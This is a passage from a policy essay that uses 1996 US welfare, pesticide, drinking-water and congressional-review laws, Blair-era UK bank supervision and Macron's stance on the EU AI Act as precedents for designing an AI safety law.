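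The threshold matters too. Two dollars a day comes to $2,190 a year for a family of three, while half the poverty line, the cutoff for deep poverty, was about $12,000 for the same family in 2023. A law could therefore push many families far into deep poverty without pushing any below $2 a day. Trisi reports that deep poverty among children in single-mother families rose from 5.4% in 1995 to 7.4% in 2005, after correcting for unreported benefits. A comparison of two years cannot prove that the law caused the increase, but the increase is consistent with the experimental results.

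Defenders point instead to overall child poverty. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative research organisation, notes that child poverty fell sharply in the 1990s and that poverty among African American children reached a record low in 2001. Both sides can be right, because fewer children were poor but more of those who stayed poor were very poor.

### What Congress repaired

Reed's prediction that Congress would have to repair the immigrant cuts proved partly right. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 restored Supplemental Security Income to most of the legal immigrants who were receiving it when Clinton signed the welfare law. In 1998 Congress restored food stamps to many immigrant children, elderly people and disabled people who were already in the country in August 1996. Most immigrants who arrived later still faced the five-year wait.

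Clinton also argued that the basic grant was too small to move so many people into jobs. The 1997 act provided $3 billion for this over two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2026), but Congress never renewed the money. Clinton had lost his bargaining power over welfare, but these repairs came in a year when Republicans wanted a balanced-budget deal and again needed his signature.

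Congress never restored the entitlement, and it left the five-year limit and the fixed grant in place. The law gave extra money to 17 states with fast-growing populations or historically low grants, but Congress stopped paying it in June 2011. The law's $2 billion recession fund ran out in early fiscal 2010, and Congress now tops it up each year. The original funding expired in 2002, and Congress has since mostly just extended the programme, often for a few months at a time. The current extension ends on 31 December 2026.

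### The 1996 election

In November 1996 Clinton won 49% of the popular vote, against 41% for Bob Dole and 8% for Ross Perot. Signing the welfare bill had denied Dole the issue, but by Edelman's account the bill was never going to change many votes, and Clinton also benefited from a growing economy. Welfare reform may have added slightly to an already comfortable margin.

Republicans kept both houses of Congress in 1996. Democrats gained only a few seats in the House and lost two in the Senate, and they didn't win a House majority again until 2006. The House Republicans who had pressed Gingrich for a welfare bill could campaign on its passage, though nobody can say how many of them would have lost if Clinton had vetoed welfare reform a third time.

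### Did reform change public opinion?

Some of Clinton's advisers, including Morris and Reed, argued that time limits and work requirements would "help create a political climate more favorable to the needy", as a New York Times article put it in 2000. They expected that once voters saw poor people as workers, voters would support more generous help and stop holding welfare against the Democrats. This was a prediction about policy feedback, the effect of a law on later public opinion and politics. Supporters of the law soon said it had come true. Will Marshall, a prominent New Democrat, wrote in 2002 that reform was restoring public confidence in the government's ability to help the poor.

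The political scientists Joe Soss and Sanford Schram tested the prediction. In *A Public Transformed* (2007) and a shorter account, *Welfare reform as a failed political strategy*, they set out two ways it might have come true. Reform might have improved welfare's image by tying it to work, or it might have removed welfare from political argument, so that voters could think about poverty without it. Either change could also have weakened the link many white voters made between welfare and race.

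They used two long-running national surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, to compare opinion under AFDC, before the campaign for reform, with opinion under TANF, from the late 1990s to 2004. They left out 1992 to 1996 because the campaign itself had made opinion swing sharply for a few years. They used several measures of each attitude and checked many of the results against people's income, education, party and values.

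Soss and Schram found that welfare did fade as a political issue. In the decade to 1986, between 8% and 12% of people mentioned welfare when asked to name the country's most important problems. The figure reached 26.6% in 1996 and fell to 4.8% in 2000. By 2004 only 4% mentioned welfare as a reason for liking or disliking a party, fewer than at any point under AFDC. The rise of other concerns, such as terrorism, may explain some of the decline, since Social Security faded in much the same way, but welfare had never before dropped so far.

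Attitudes to the poor did not improve. People were as likely as before to blame poverty on lack of effort. White respondents who thought black people lacked motivation were still much more likely to oppose welfare spending. Opposition to raising poor people's living standards and to reducing the gap between rich and poor grew after 1996. Welfare had as many opponents as before, and they were no more likely to identify with the Democrats or vote for them.

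In 2001 about 61% of people who knew about the welfare reform said it was working well, and the reason they gave most often was that it made people work. But only about half of the public knew that welfare had changed at all. Soss and Schram's explanation is that welfare was highly visible but remote from most people's lives. AFDC never served more than 6% of the population, so most voters judged it as a symbol, without any experience that could correct them. Requiring people to work also suggests that they would otherwise refuse. Soss and Schram compare this to tough sentencing laws, which may be popular but don't make anyone think better of criminals. And because the new programme still looked like "welfare" beside Social Security, which people feel they have earned, the old distinction between deserving and undeserving recipients survived.

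Soss and Schram studied a single law with no comparison country, so they can't rule out that opinion would have hardened even more without the reform. Their evidence is also consistent with some political gain for Clinton, who did neutralise an issue that Republicans had used against Democrats. But the larger promise that harsh rules would later make voters generous failed.

### Would a veto have led to a worse law?

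Clinton's defenders reply that the law should be compared with what would have followed a third veto. They argue that Republicans would have campaigned on the veto and come back with a harsher bill, perhaps one that turned Medicaid into a block grant as well.

The argument that a veto would have led to a harsher law is weak for the years just after 1996. Clinton remained president until January 2001, so a harsher law would have needed his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The same Republican leadership that might have punished him for a veto agreed to restore some immigrants' benefits in 1997. He could also have kept approving state welfare experiments while AFDC's guarantee and open-ended funding stayed in place.

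The defence is stronger for the following decade. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress from 2003 to 2006, and an unreformed AFDC would have been an obvious target. Instead, they tightened TANF's work standards in early 2006, after broader bills had failed for several years. That may mean they didn't want to go much further, or only that they already had most of what they wanted. The defence is therefore plausible, but it depends on events a decade away that nobody in the Cabinet Room could have predicted.

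### Who paid

Among recipients, parents who could neither keep a job nor get aid lost the most. Trisi counts 2.8 million single mothers without paid work in 2025, and slightly fewer than one million families who received TANF at any point that year. In 1996, AFDC served more families than there were single mothers without paid work. TANF benefits are at or below 60% of the poverty line in every state. Other parents gained, particularly those who found steady work during the boom and could add the tax credit to their wages. The evidence does not support the claim that the law pushed millions of children below two dollars a day.

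The Democratic Party's losses were smaller and harder to measure. It accepted a law that half its House members opposed and won no lasting loyalty from the voters the law was supposed to reassure. In return, it got some relief from the attacks over welfare that had hurt it for decades. No good evidence shows that the party would have won back the House if Clinton had vetoed the law.

The harm to later policy took longest to appear. Clinton's vetoes had saved the Medicaid guarantee and the national food stamp programme, now called SNAP. In 2025 a Republican Congress introduced a work requirement for Medicaid and widened the one in food stamps, as CBPP's *At Its 30th Anniversary, TANF Is Neither A Success Nor A Model* describes. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the food stamp change would take benefits from 2.4 million people in an average month. CBPP expects that seven million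 or more could lose Medicaid.

Republicans might well have made the Medicaid changes without the example of 1996, so the welfare law isn't solely to blame for them. The link to food stamps is more direct. Clinton signed a three-month limit on food stamps for younger adults without children, and the 2025 law extended it to older adults and some parents.

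## Did safety laws passed in 1996 as regulatory relief keep people safe?

Clinton signed a pesticide law and a drinking water law in the first week of August 1996, about two weeks before the welfare bill. Both are closer precedents for an AI safety law than welfare reform is, because they protect the public from technical hazards. Republicans presented both as relief from unworkable regulation. The pesticide law tightened protection, while the water law brought money and better information but very few new limits. A third law from the same Congress, the Congressional Review Act, has since helped Republicans cancel 39 federal rules.

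### The end of a zero-risk rule

From 1958, US law banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. This ban, the Delaney clause, did not cover pesticide residues on raw crops. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated those by weighing public health against the need for a plentiful and affordable food supply (Mintzer and Osteen 1997, *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food*). But if processing concentrated a residue, the law treated it as an additive. EPA could therefore allow a fungicide on apples but have to ban it from applesauce, even where the risk to people was close to zero.

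The rule also became stricter as laboratory equipment improved. Representative Dave Camp, a Michigan Republican, said in the Congressional Record for 23 July 1996 that laboratories could detect one part per million in the 1950s and could now detect parts per trillion, enough to find a glass of beer in Lake Michigan. EPA tried to disregard very small cancer risks in processed food, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled in *Les v. Reilly* that the law did not allow it. EPA then agreed to phase out some fungicides as of 1996.

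Farmers stood to lose more than the applesauce market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, when EPA revoked a limit for processed food, it also revoked the matching limit for the raw crop. The libertarian Cato Institute says that only Congress could save the fungicides, and that food processors knew they would probably have to give something up in return.

EPA's *Summary of the Food Quality Protection Act* lists the main terms they accepted. EPA could allow a pesticide residue on any food, raw or processed, only if it found "a reasonable certainty of no harm". It had to add up a person's exposure from food, water and household use, and count together pesticides that harm the body in the same way. It had to apply an extra tenfold safety margin for children unless it had adequate data to support a different one. It had ten years to check every existing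 limit against the new standard.

In return, the zero-risk rule no longer applied to pesticides, though it still applies to other food additives. Manufacturers got easier approval for pesticides used on small crops, and EPA could allow slightly higher residues where a pesticide prevented a greater health risk or a serious disruption of the food supply. The law also stopped states from enforcing residue limits stricter than recently set federal ones. In September 1996, less than eight weeks after the signing, EPA cancelled 17 bans it had issued under the old rules (*Withdrawal of Pesticide Tolerance Revocations*, 1996).

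Negotiators had dropped a broader preemption clause that would have overridden local rules on where and how people use pesticides. States therefore kept their power over spraying but lost it over residues, where federal law now set a strict standard.

The House passed the bill by 417 to 0 on 23 July and the Senate approved it the next day without a recorded vote. Supermarket News described it as the end of years of negotiations between grocers, food processors, consumer groups and government. Each side described it differently, and both descriptions were accurate. Representative Gil Gutknecht, a Minnesota Republican, said it proved that this Congress "not only talks about regulatory reform, but acts on it", while Clinton praised its health standard and its safeguards for children.

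### The tenfold margin and the ten-year review

To see what the tenfold margin does, suppose a pesticide damages nerves, and animals show no harm at doses of up to 10 milligrams (mg) per kilogram of body weight a day.

1. Regulators divide this by 10, because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others. The safe dose is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 mg per kilogram a day.
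2. The 1996 law adds another division by 10 for children, so the safe dose falls to 0.01 mg.
3. A child who weighs 15 kilograms can then take in 15 × 0.01 = 0.15 mg a day. The older margin would have allowed 1.5 mg.
4. If the child eats 300 grams of applesauce a day and has no other exposure, the applesauce can contain 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5 mg per kilogram, compared with 5 mg before.
5. Now suppose the child also takes in 0.06 mg from tap water and a treated lawn. The law counts this too, which leaves 0.09 mg for the applesauce and lowers the limit to 0.3 mg per kilogram.

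The final limit is about 17 times lower than the one the older margin would have allowed. Real assessments are more complicated because they use survey data on what children eat and cover every crop on which farmers use the pesticide. For many carcinogens, EPA instead estimates the extra lifetime risk of cancer and generally accepts about one in a million. That standard is strict, but it gave industry real relief because it doesn't require zero risk.

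The extra margin is only a default. EPA can use a smaller one if it has adequate data on children, and it often has. But if the data are missing, the stricter limit applies.

EPA had to review 9,721 existing limits within ten years, a third of them within three years and two-thirds within six. It finished more than 99% by the ten-year deadline and the last 84 in September 2007, according to EPA's *Tolerance Reassessment*. By its own count, the agency revoked or modified almost 4,000 limits, about 41%.

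That figure probably overstates the gain in safety. A modified limit could go up as well as down, and some of the limits EPA revoked were for uses that had already ended. The figure is also a count of limits, not illnesses, so it doesn't measure how many people the law protected. Still, the review covered 1,691 limits for organophosphates, insecticides that attack the nervous system, and 2,008 for carcinogens. Some of these pesticides had been on the market for decades, and without the law EPA would have had much less reason to reexamine them.

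### Drinking water without a quota

The drinking water law also replaced a schedule from 1986, when Congress, impatient with EPA's slow pace, ordered it to set limits for 83 contaminants within three years and for 25 more every three years after that. By the early 1990s there was broad agreement that this schedule was too ambitious and ignored which contaminants were most dangerous, according to *Safe Drinking Water Act Amendments of 1996* (Tiemann 1999). EPA had missed many deadlines, and small towns had to pay for treatment without federal help. In 1993 the parasite Cryptosporidium spread through Milwaukee's water supply and caused an outbreak of disease. Members of Congress worried that the quota was distracting EPA from germs that make people ill immediately.

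The 1996 amendments passed by 392 to 30 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. They abolished the quota. Instead, EPA must publish a list of candidate contaminants every five years and decide whether to regulate at least five of them. It can regulate a contaminant only if three conditions hold:

- The contaminant may harm people's health.
- It occurs, or probably occurs, in public water often enough and at high enough levels to matter.
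- Regulating it offers a "meaningful opportunity" to reduce the risk, in the sole judgement of the head of EPA.

EPA must then estimate the costs and benefits of the limit it proposes. Before 1996 it had to set limits as close to the safe level as large water systems could reasonably afford. Now it can choose a weaker limit if the benefits of the stricter one would not justify the costs. EPA has used this power twice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (2024). It set the uranium limit at 30 micrograms per litre when 20 was feasible, and the arsenic limit at 10 when 3 was feasible. The new arsenic limit was still far below the old one of 50.

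Supporters of stricter rules also made gains. Congress created a loan fund to help communities pay for treatment and gave it about $2.8 billion in its first three years. Water suppliers had to warn customers within 24 hours, instead of two weeks, of violations that could seriously harm their health. When EPA revises a limit, the new one must protect health at least as well as the old one.

The law also required water suppliers to send customers an annual report on the contaminants in their water. This was a right-to-know rule, which relies on the public to react to the published information. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts and found that the rule led larger utilities, which had to mail the reports to customers, to commit roughly 30% to 44% fewer violations. The study covers only one state, but it is good evidence that publicity can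 improve compliance with existing limits. Publicity is less useful for a contaminant that has no limit, because customers have nothing to compare the reading with.

New limits became rare. The number of regulated contaminants rose from 23 in 1986 to 83 in 1995, but only to 100 by 2024. Eleven of the 17 additions came by 2006 under provisions other than the new selection process, including a schedule for disinfectants and germs that Congress wrote into the law. The new process produced no limits until 2024. EPA completed rounds of decisions in 2003, 2008 and 2016 without choosing to regulate any contaminant.

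When EPA declined to set a limit, it usually said that the contaminant was rare or the risk was low, and in many cases it was probably right. The old quota would have required more than 200 new limits by 2024, many for substances that hardly anyone drinks. But EPA also lacked evidence. In the fourth round, it could not decide on 84 candidates because they lacked a peer-reviewed health assessment, national measurements, or both.

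Perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel that can interfere with the thyroid, shows how long the process can take even when EPA has data. The agency leaned against regulating it in 2008, decided to regulate it in 2011, proposed a limit in 2019 and withdrew the 2011 decision in 2020. A federal court overturned the withdrawal in 2023. In spring 2024, EPA's regulatory agenda still listed no date for a limit.

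### The PFAS limits

In April 2024 EPA finally set drinking water limits for six PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals that it linked to liver damage, low birth weight and some cancers. The limit is 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS, the two best-known, and 10 for three others, with a separate limit for certain mixtures. EPA projected that the rule would prevent 9,614 deaths over the following decades (Vargas 2026, *EPA's Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS*).

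The Trump administration now wants to undo much of this. In May 2026 EPA proposed to scrap the limits for all but PFOA and PFOS, and to let water systems apply for a two-year extension, until 2031, to meet those two. Neither proposal was final by 21 November 2026 (Jones 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*), so the 2024 rule still stands. Industry groups and utilities are also challenging the rule in court. In January 2026 the court refused EPA's request to strike down four of the limits without a full hearing, and it heard the case on 18 September (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*).

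EPA argues that the procedure behind the 2024 rule was unlawful because, in March 2023, the agency proposed to regulate the chemicals and proposed the limits at the same time. It does not argue that the chemicals are safer than it thought. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings Set to Shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026) suggests that EPA chose this argument because of the ban on weakening a finished limit, since a claim of procedural error may be easier to defend in court than a change of mind about health. The protection Congress wrote in 1996 has therefore made the rollback harder, though it may not prevent it.

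If EPA wins, future limits will probably take longer too. Vargas explains that the agency would have to hold one round of public comment on whether to regulate a contaminant and then another on the limit, and opponents could sue after each. Even without that extra step, the selection process has led to limits for six contaminants in 28 years.

The proposal also shows how missing data can distort a cost-benefit test. EPA estimates that dropping the limits would save $11.6 million a year but lose $6.7 million in health benefits. These figures cover only one of the four chemicals, because EPA has too little information on how often the other three occur.

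### A faster way to cancel rules

Congress left most of the detail in both laws to EPA. A few months earlier, it had passed the Congressional Review Act, which gave it a quick way to cancel agency rules. Clinton signed the act in March 1996 as part of a bill that also raised the federal debt limit. The bill passed the House 328 to 91 and the Senate without a recorded vote.

Under the act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress, and members then have 60 legislative days to introduce a resolution against it. If the Senate votes in time, the resolution needs only a simple majority there, while most bills need 60 votes. If the president signs it, the rule is void, and the agency can't issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

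A president will normally veto an attempt to cancel his own administration's rules, so the act matters most when a new president takes office. If Congress adjourns before the 60 days are up, the count starts again in the next session. A new Congress and president can therefore cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration.

The first rule Congress overturned was issued under Clinton. In November 2000 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required employers to reduce injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive work. OSHA expected the rule to prevent about 4.6 million injuries over ten years and to cost employers $4.5 billion a year, though business groups estimated a much higher cost. In March 2001 the Senate voted 56 to 44 to overturn it, with six Democrats joining the Republicans, and the House followed by 223 to 206. George W. Bush signed the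 resolution on 20 March. OSHA has never issued another general rule on these injuries.

Congress did not use the act successfully again until 2017, when Republicans cancelled 14 late Obama-era rules. They also cancelled two actions of the consumer finance regulator, one later that year and one in 2018. Democrats cancelled three Trump-era rules in 2021. In 2025 Congress and Trump cancelled 22 actions of the Biden administration, which brought the total to 42. Trump signed 38 of these, according to Ballotpedia (2025).

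Nine of the 22 did not fit the act's usual pattern, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*. Three were waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards. The Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had concluded that these waivers were not rules. The other six were federal land plans, one of them from 2022. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, ran the White House office that reviewed regulations under Biden, so he has a side in this argument, but the sequence of events supports his claim that Congress now uses the act more broadly than before.

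Agencies issued more than 109,000 rules between 1996 and March 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*, and Congress has used the act to cancel very few of them. The act's larger effect may be on timing. The Biden administration hurried to finish its most important rules before August 2024, when new rules became open to cancellation by the next Congress. It issued the PFAS limits in April, which is one reason the Trump administration has to repeal them through ordinary rulemaking, which is slower.

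Advocates also lost some apparent victories because of timing. In five of the 2025 cases, they had sued an agency and won a court deadline for a new rule. The deadlines fell late in Biden's term, Congress cancelled the rules, and the agencies now can't issue similar ones. Deadlines a year earlier would have served the advocates better.

### Why the pesticide law worked better

The wide support these laws had in Congress is a poor guide to what they achieved. The Telecommunications Act, which Clinton signed in February 1996, passed the House by 414 to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5. It opened local telephone service to competition, overrode state laws that kept competitors out, and abolished the national cap on how many radio stations one company could own. The broadcaster Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to more than 1,200 in a few years. To deal with harmful material on the internet,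 the act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online and protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. The indecency provisions were the part meant to protect the public, and the Supreme Court struck down the main ones in 1997. Companies kept their protection from lawsuits for decades afterwards.

The pesticide and water laws differ more in design. Both gave EPA deadlines, but EPA could meet the water deadline by deciding not to regulate anything. Under the pesticide law, it had to review every limit and could keep a limit only if it found the residue safe.

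Missing evidence also had opposite effects on pesticide and drinking water limits. If EPA knew too little about how a pesticide affected children, it made the limit up to ten times stricter, which gave the manufacturer a good reason to pay for studies. EPA set no limit for a water contaminant it knew too little about, so the utilities that would have had to remove the contaminant had no reason to find out more.

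A deadline matters most when the regulated industry benefits from inaction. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Pesticide Residues in Food and Recent Actions on Chlorpyrifos* notes that old pesticide limits stayed in force until EPA reviewed them. Without the ten-year deadline, manufacturers could have kept the old limits indefinitely. But deadlines don't always work. The water law ordered EPA to revise the arsenic limit by 1 January 2001 and to set a radon limit within four years. EPA issued the arsenic rule that January but still had not set a radon limit by 2024.

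The two laws also regulate different kinds of problem, which may explain part of the gap. A company needs EPA's permission to sell a pesticide, so it has a strong incentive to provide the evidence EPA demands. No one applies for permission to have perchlorate in the water, so EPA has no applicant to demand evidence from. A frontier AI model is more like a pesticide, because a company wants to release it and knows more about it than anyone else. A law that required the company to show that its safeguards work would use that incentive and knowledge, whereas a law that only told CAISI to consider setting standards would repeat the weakness of the water law.

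A safety duty is also harder to remove when Congress writes it into a statute, because the Congressional Review Act applies only to agency rules. The tenfold margin for children is in the pesticide law, so opponents would need to pass an ordinary bill to remove it, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. The workplace injury rule existed only as a regulation, and Congress cancelled it about two months after it took effect.

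## What happened when Blair and Macron took up the case against regulation?

A statutory duty is hard to repeal, but politicians can affect how it is enforced without changing the law. British ministers did this to bank supervision under Tony Blair. Emmanuel Macron later made a similar case against European AI rules. He won a delay to some of them, but the ones he fought hardest are in force.

### New Labour and the City of London

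Labour lost four general elections in a row between 1979 and 1992, and many voters did not trust it to run the economy. Blair, who became leader in 1994, and Gordon Brown, his chancellor (finance minister) from 1997, set out to win that trust. In the 1997 campaign they promised not to raise income tax rates and to stay within the Conservatives' spending plans for two years. They also courted the City of London, the country's financial centre, which had long regarded Labour as hostile. Under an unwritten settlement, the City would be free to grow, and Labour would spend the City's taxes on schools and hospitals. New Labour reversed Morris's rule in *Power Plays*, using a Conservative tool to pay for Labour's goals.

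Labour began by creating a financial regulator that was, on paper, stronger than any the City had faced before. In 1997 Brown took banking supervision away from the Bank of England and gave it to the new Financial Services Authority (FSA), which also absorbed several other regulators, including some that the industry had run itself. The FSA received its full powers in December 2001, but Parliament told it to take account of innovation and Britain's international competitiveness, according to an FSA memorandum published by Mondo Visione.

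The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) explains how it supervised large banks before the financial crisis:

1. Supervisors scored each risk by multiplying the harm it could do by the probability that it would happen.
2. Every two years or so, they sent the bank's board a letter describing the main risks, with a list of actions to reduce them.
3. They largely left the bank's managers to carry out those actions, and relied on its own auditors and risk managers to spot problems.
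4. From 2006, a well-run and cooperative bank could earn a "regulatory dividend", such as less frequent assessments or a lower requirement for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses.

Supervisors did not see it as their job to ask whether the bank's strategy was sensible. Politicians called this approach "light touch", a phrase the FSA avoided. In May 2005 Brown promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch".

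### Blair's speech and the regulator's reply

Two days later, and three weeks after Labour's third election victory in a row, Blair gave his *Speech on Risk and the State* (2005). Most of it was about other things, such as teachers who had stopped taking children on trips for fear of lawsuits, and a council that took down hanging baskets although none had fallen in 18 years. His main argument was that regulators lean towards caution because the public blames them for missing a danger but never thanks them for deciding that a small risk is worth taking. He also acknowledged that Britain's regulation was already very light by international standards.

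Blair mentioned the Financial Services Authority in only part of one sentence, saying that perfectly respectable companies saw it as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business". He offered no example.

Financial trade bodies backed Blair's comments on the FSA. According to Professional Adviser's *Trade bodies back Blair's FSA comments*, financial advisers complained that they had to give clients four documents before starting a conversation. The complaint was about paperwork for small firms selling to the public, not how closely the FSA watched big banks. *Government Critical Of FSA* (2005) reported that Downing Street and the Treasury then said Blair had only been describing how businesses perceived the regulator.

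Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, wrote to Blair to protest that the remarks were "damaging to our influence", according to Accountancy Age's *FSA slams Blair over criticism*. But he defended the FSA mainly by showing how little it troubled the banks. According to Black (2015), in *The FSA's Defense Against Blair's Attack on it*, McCarthy wrote that American regulators had 30 full-time staff, plus specialists, inside Citibank's parent company, Citi. The FSA had six people on HSBC, the nearest British equivalent, none of them full time or based there. McCarthy added that FSA enforcement actions had fallen by two-thirds in three years, and that it preferred to send chief executives warning letters.

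Black is a fierce critic who accuses the banks of systematic fraud, but the FSA's later report confirms the HSBC figure and the purpose of the letter. The FSA at first refused to publish the letter. It released it with two sentences missing during an investigation by the Information Commissioner, according to the ICO's *Financial Services Authority* (2007).

These staffing levels predate Blair's speech, so it cannot have caused them. The letter is better evidence of what the FSA thought ministers wanted to hear. McCarthy could have replied that a regulator should sometimes inconvenience very large banks. *FSA chief McCarthy apologises to City for watchdog's 'failures'*, a later article in The Independent, reports that he also apologised to the City for unfair enforcement procedures. That apology followed a legal clash with the insurer Legal & General, so politics was not the only pressure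 on him.

### Four and a half people for RBS

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) employed 226,400 people in more than 50 countries at the end of 2007. In October 2008 it ran out of funding, and the government put £45.5 billion into it. By December 2011 the public's stake was worth about £20 billion. The FSA's report records how many people had been supervising the bank:

| Date | Supervisors assigned to RBS |
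|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 |
| October 2006 | 7.5 |
| September 2007 | 5 |
| October 2007 | 4.5 |
| October 2008 | 7 |
| June 2011 | 23 |

Specialists elsewhere in the FSA helped, and the figures for 2007 and 2008 are half the size of a team that also covered Barclays. Even so, staffing was lowest in the month when RBS completed its takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, the largest and riskiest part of its expansion. Early in the bid, ABN AMRO had given RBS "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information. The law did not require RBS to get the FSA's approval, and the FSA did not examine the risks in any depth.

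In 2005 the FSA's supervisors identified RBS's commercial property lending as a key risk and considered capping its commercial lending, but decided that growth was a matter for the bank's board. The next year they gave RBS a regulatory dividend, and between 2005 and 2007 they cut the number of issues on its action list from 42 to 16. Of the 61 major topics the FSA's own board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007, only one concerned the financial soundness of banks. The board focused much of its attention on the mis-selling of financial products, which had caused several recent scandals.

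### What the FSA said about political pressure

Adair Turner became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, as the crisis reached its worst point. In March 2009 he published *The Turner Review* for the FSA, which calls "light touch" something of a caricature. Its section on the FSA's past approach blames the belief that markets correct themselves and that a bank's managers understand its risks better than any regulator, and does not mention ministers.

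Turner was blunter in person, telling MPs in February 2009 that all the pressure on the FSA had been to explain "why are you being so heavy and intrusive", as the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2009) reported. By 2011 the FSA was saying the same in print, describing a "sustained political emphasis" on light touch and on London's competitive position, and quoting Brown and Ed Balls, then a Treasury minister. It also judged that if its leaders had proposed tighter limits on banks before mid-2007, they would almost certainly have faced complaints that they were damaging London.

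An organisation explaining its own failure has a reason to share the blame, and nobody can test what would have happened to proposals that were never made. The speeches and McCarthy's letter are stronger evidence because they date from the time. They show that ministers publicly asked for restraint and that the FSA's leaders felt they had to prove they were exercising it, but not that any minister intervened in the supervision of RBS.

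The Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) found Turner's account of political pressure plausible but did not accept it as an excuse. It pointed out that the FSA was independent by law and "did not need permission from politicians" to do its job. In 2016 a later Treasury Committee, examining the failure of the bank HBOS, added that regulators who come under such pressure have a duty to tell Parliament. Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures* reproduces the 2016 conclusions.

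The committee was right about the law, but legal independence protects a regulator from orders more than from the prospect of ministers, newspapers and the industry all calling it a drag on the economy. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, told MPs that after almost ten years of huge profits, the banks would have asked what right the FSA had to call their risks excessive. The FSA could not have proved that the risks were excessive until the crash.

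Triangulation made this worse in a way that is easy to miss when listing concessions. Once Labour had adopted the Conservatives' case for a lightly regulated City, neither main party had a reason to argue for stricter supervision. Turner told MPs that speeches on both sides of the House had expressed the same philosophy. A few politicians dissented, such as the Liberal Democrat Vince Cable, who warned about household debt, but the FSA could not expect much help from the opposition if it confronted a bank.

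Labour later took the blame for an approach that its opponents had also supported. When the RBS report came out in December 2011, the Conservative minister Hoban blamed "political dogma" in *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury* and singled out Balls, by then Labour's economic spokesman.

### Countries without this politics had a crisis too

The FSA's own *Turner Review* makes it harder to blame Blair and Brown. It compares British supervision with that of the United States, Canada and Spain. American regulators had more than 30 examiners at Citibank checking individual loan files, but did no better than Britain's at preventing bank failures. Canada, much like Britain, had few supervisors per bank, and its banks came through the crisis well. Spain supervised its banks intensively and was also doing well in early 2009. Turner concluded that supervisory style did not clearly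 explain which countries succeeded.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The United States had its own push for deregulation, and Clinton signed laws in 1999 and 2000 that let banks combine with securities firms and exempted most derivatives from regulation. Spain's success did not last, as its savings banks needed a European rescue in 2012. Germany supports the counter-argument better. Its politicians had no City of London to protect, yet several of its state-owned regional banks lost heavily on American mortgage securities.

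Global rules also mattered more than any British speech. An international committee of regulators in Basel set the capital standards that allowed RBS to grow so large on so little capital, and experts around the world admired those standards. The FSA estimated that RBS's core capital at the end of 2007 was about 2% of its risk-weighted assets, on the stricter definition that regulators adopted after the crisis. The new standard for a bank like RBS is at least 9.5%. Under that standard, RBS could not have launched its bid for ABN AMRO, no matter how few supervisors it had.

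So Britain would very probably have had a banking crisis even without light-touch politics, but the politics made the FSA less likely to notice trouble at particular banks and less willing to act when it did. The extra cost can't be measured, though RBS was so large that even modestly restraining its growth might have saved the public billions.

Canada's experience suggests that fixed rules work better than courageous supervisors. Its banks faced a fixed limit on total borrowing relative to capital, and Canadian law required insurance on any mortgage with a deposit below 20%. Supervisors could apply either rule without having to win an argument with a profitable bank. Turner thought these limits might have mattered more than supervisory style, and the Treasury Committee also wanted automatic tools that would slow lending in a boom. Three or four countries are too few to prove this, but it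 fits the pesticide law of 1996, where a default limit accounted for much of the law's effect.

### Macron and "at the same time"

Macron was economy minister under a Socialist president, François Hollande, before he founded his own party in 2016. His habit of joining left-wing and right-wing ideas with the words *en même temps* ("at the same time") was so well known that crowds chanted the phrase at his rallies. While Clinton and Blair had borrowed from the other party as leaders of their own, Macron recruited politicians from both sides and chose a prime minister and an economy minister from the centre-right.

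Macron's first big reform, in September 2017, changed labour law. He capped court awards for unfair dismissal, at 20 months' pay for the longest-serving employees, and made it easier for small firms to negotiate terms without a union. At the same time, he raised statutory redundancy pay by a quarter, and he later extended unemployment insurance to some people who resigned. Like Clinton's 1994 welfare plan, this offered something to each side. Unemployment fell from about 9.5% in 2017 to a little over 7% in early 2023, although the economic recovery and subsidised apprenticeships also helped. He also replaced the wealth tax with a narrower tax on property, and opponents soon called him the president of the rich.

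### The fight over the AI Act in 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It banned a few uses of AI and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It contained little about general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of these models, and by October most governments seemed ready to accept stricter rules for the most powerful ones.

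In November, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, because the risk lay in how people applied it. For general-purpose models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a standard description of each model, covering its capabilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could add them later if companies broke the code.

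The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" follows the pattern of Macron's *en même temps*, but it had little content, because a code is mandatory only if companies face consequences for ignoring it. The argument for regulating uses of AI rather than models was more substantial, and many engineers agreed with it. But a small firm building a product on someone else's model cannot test that model for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, so a law confined to uses puts the duty on the wrong company.

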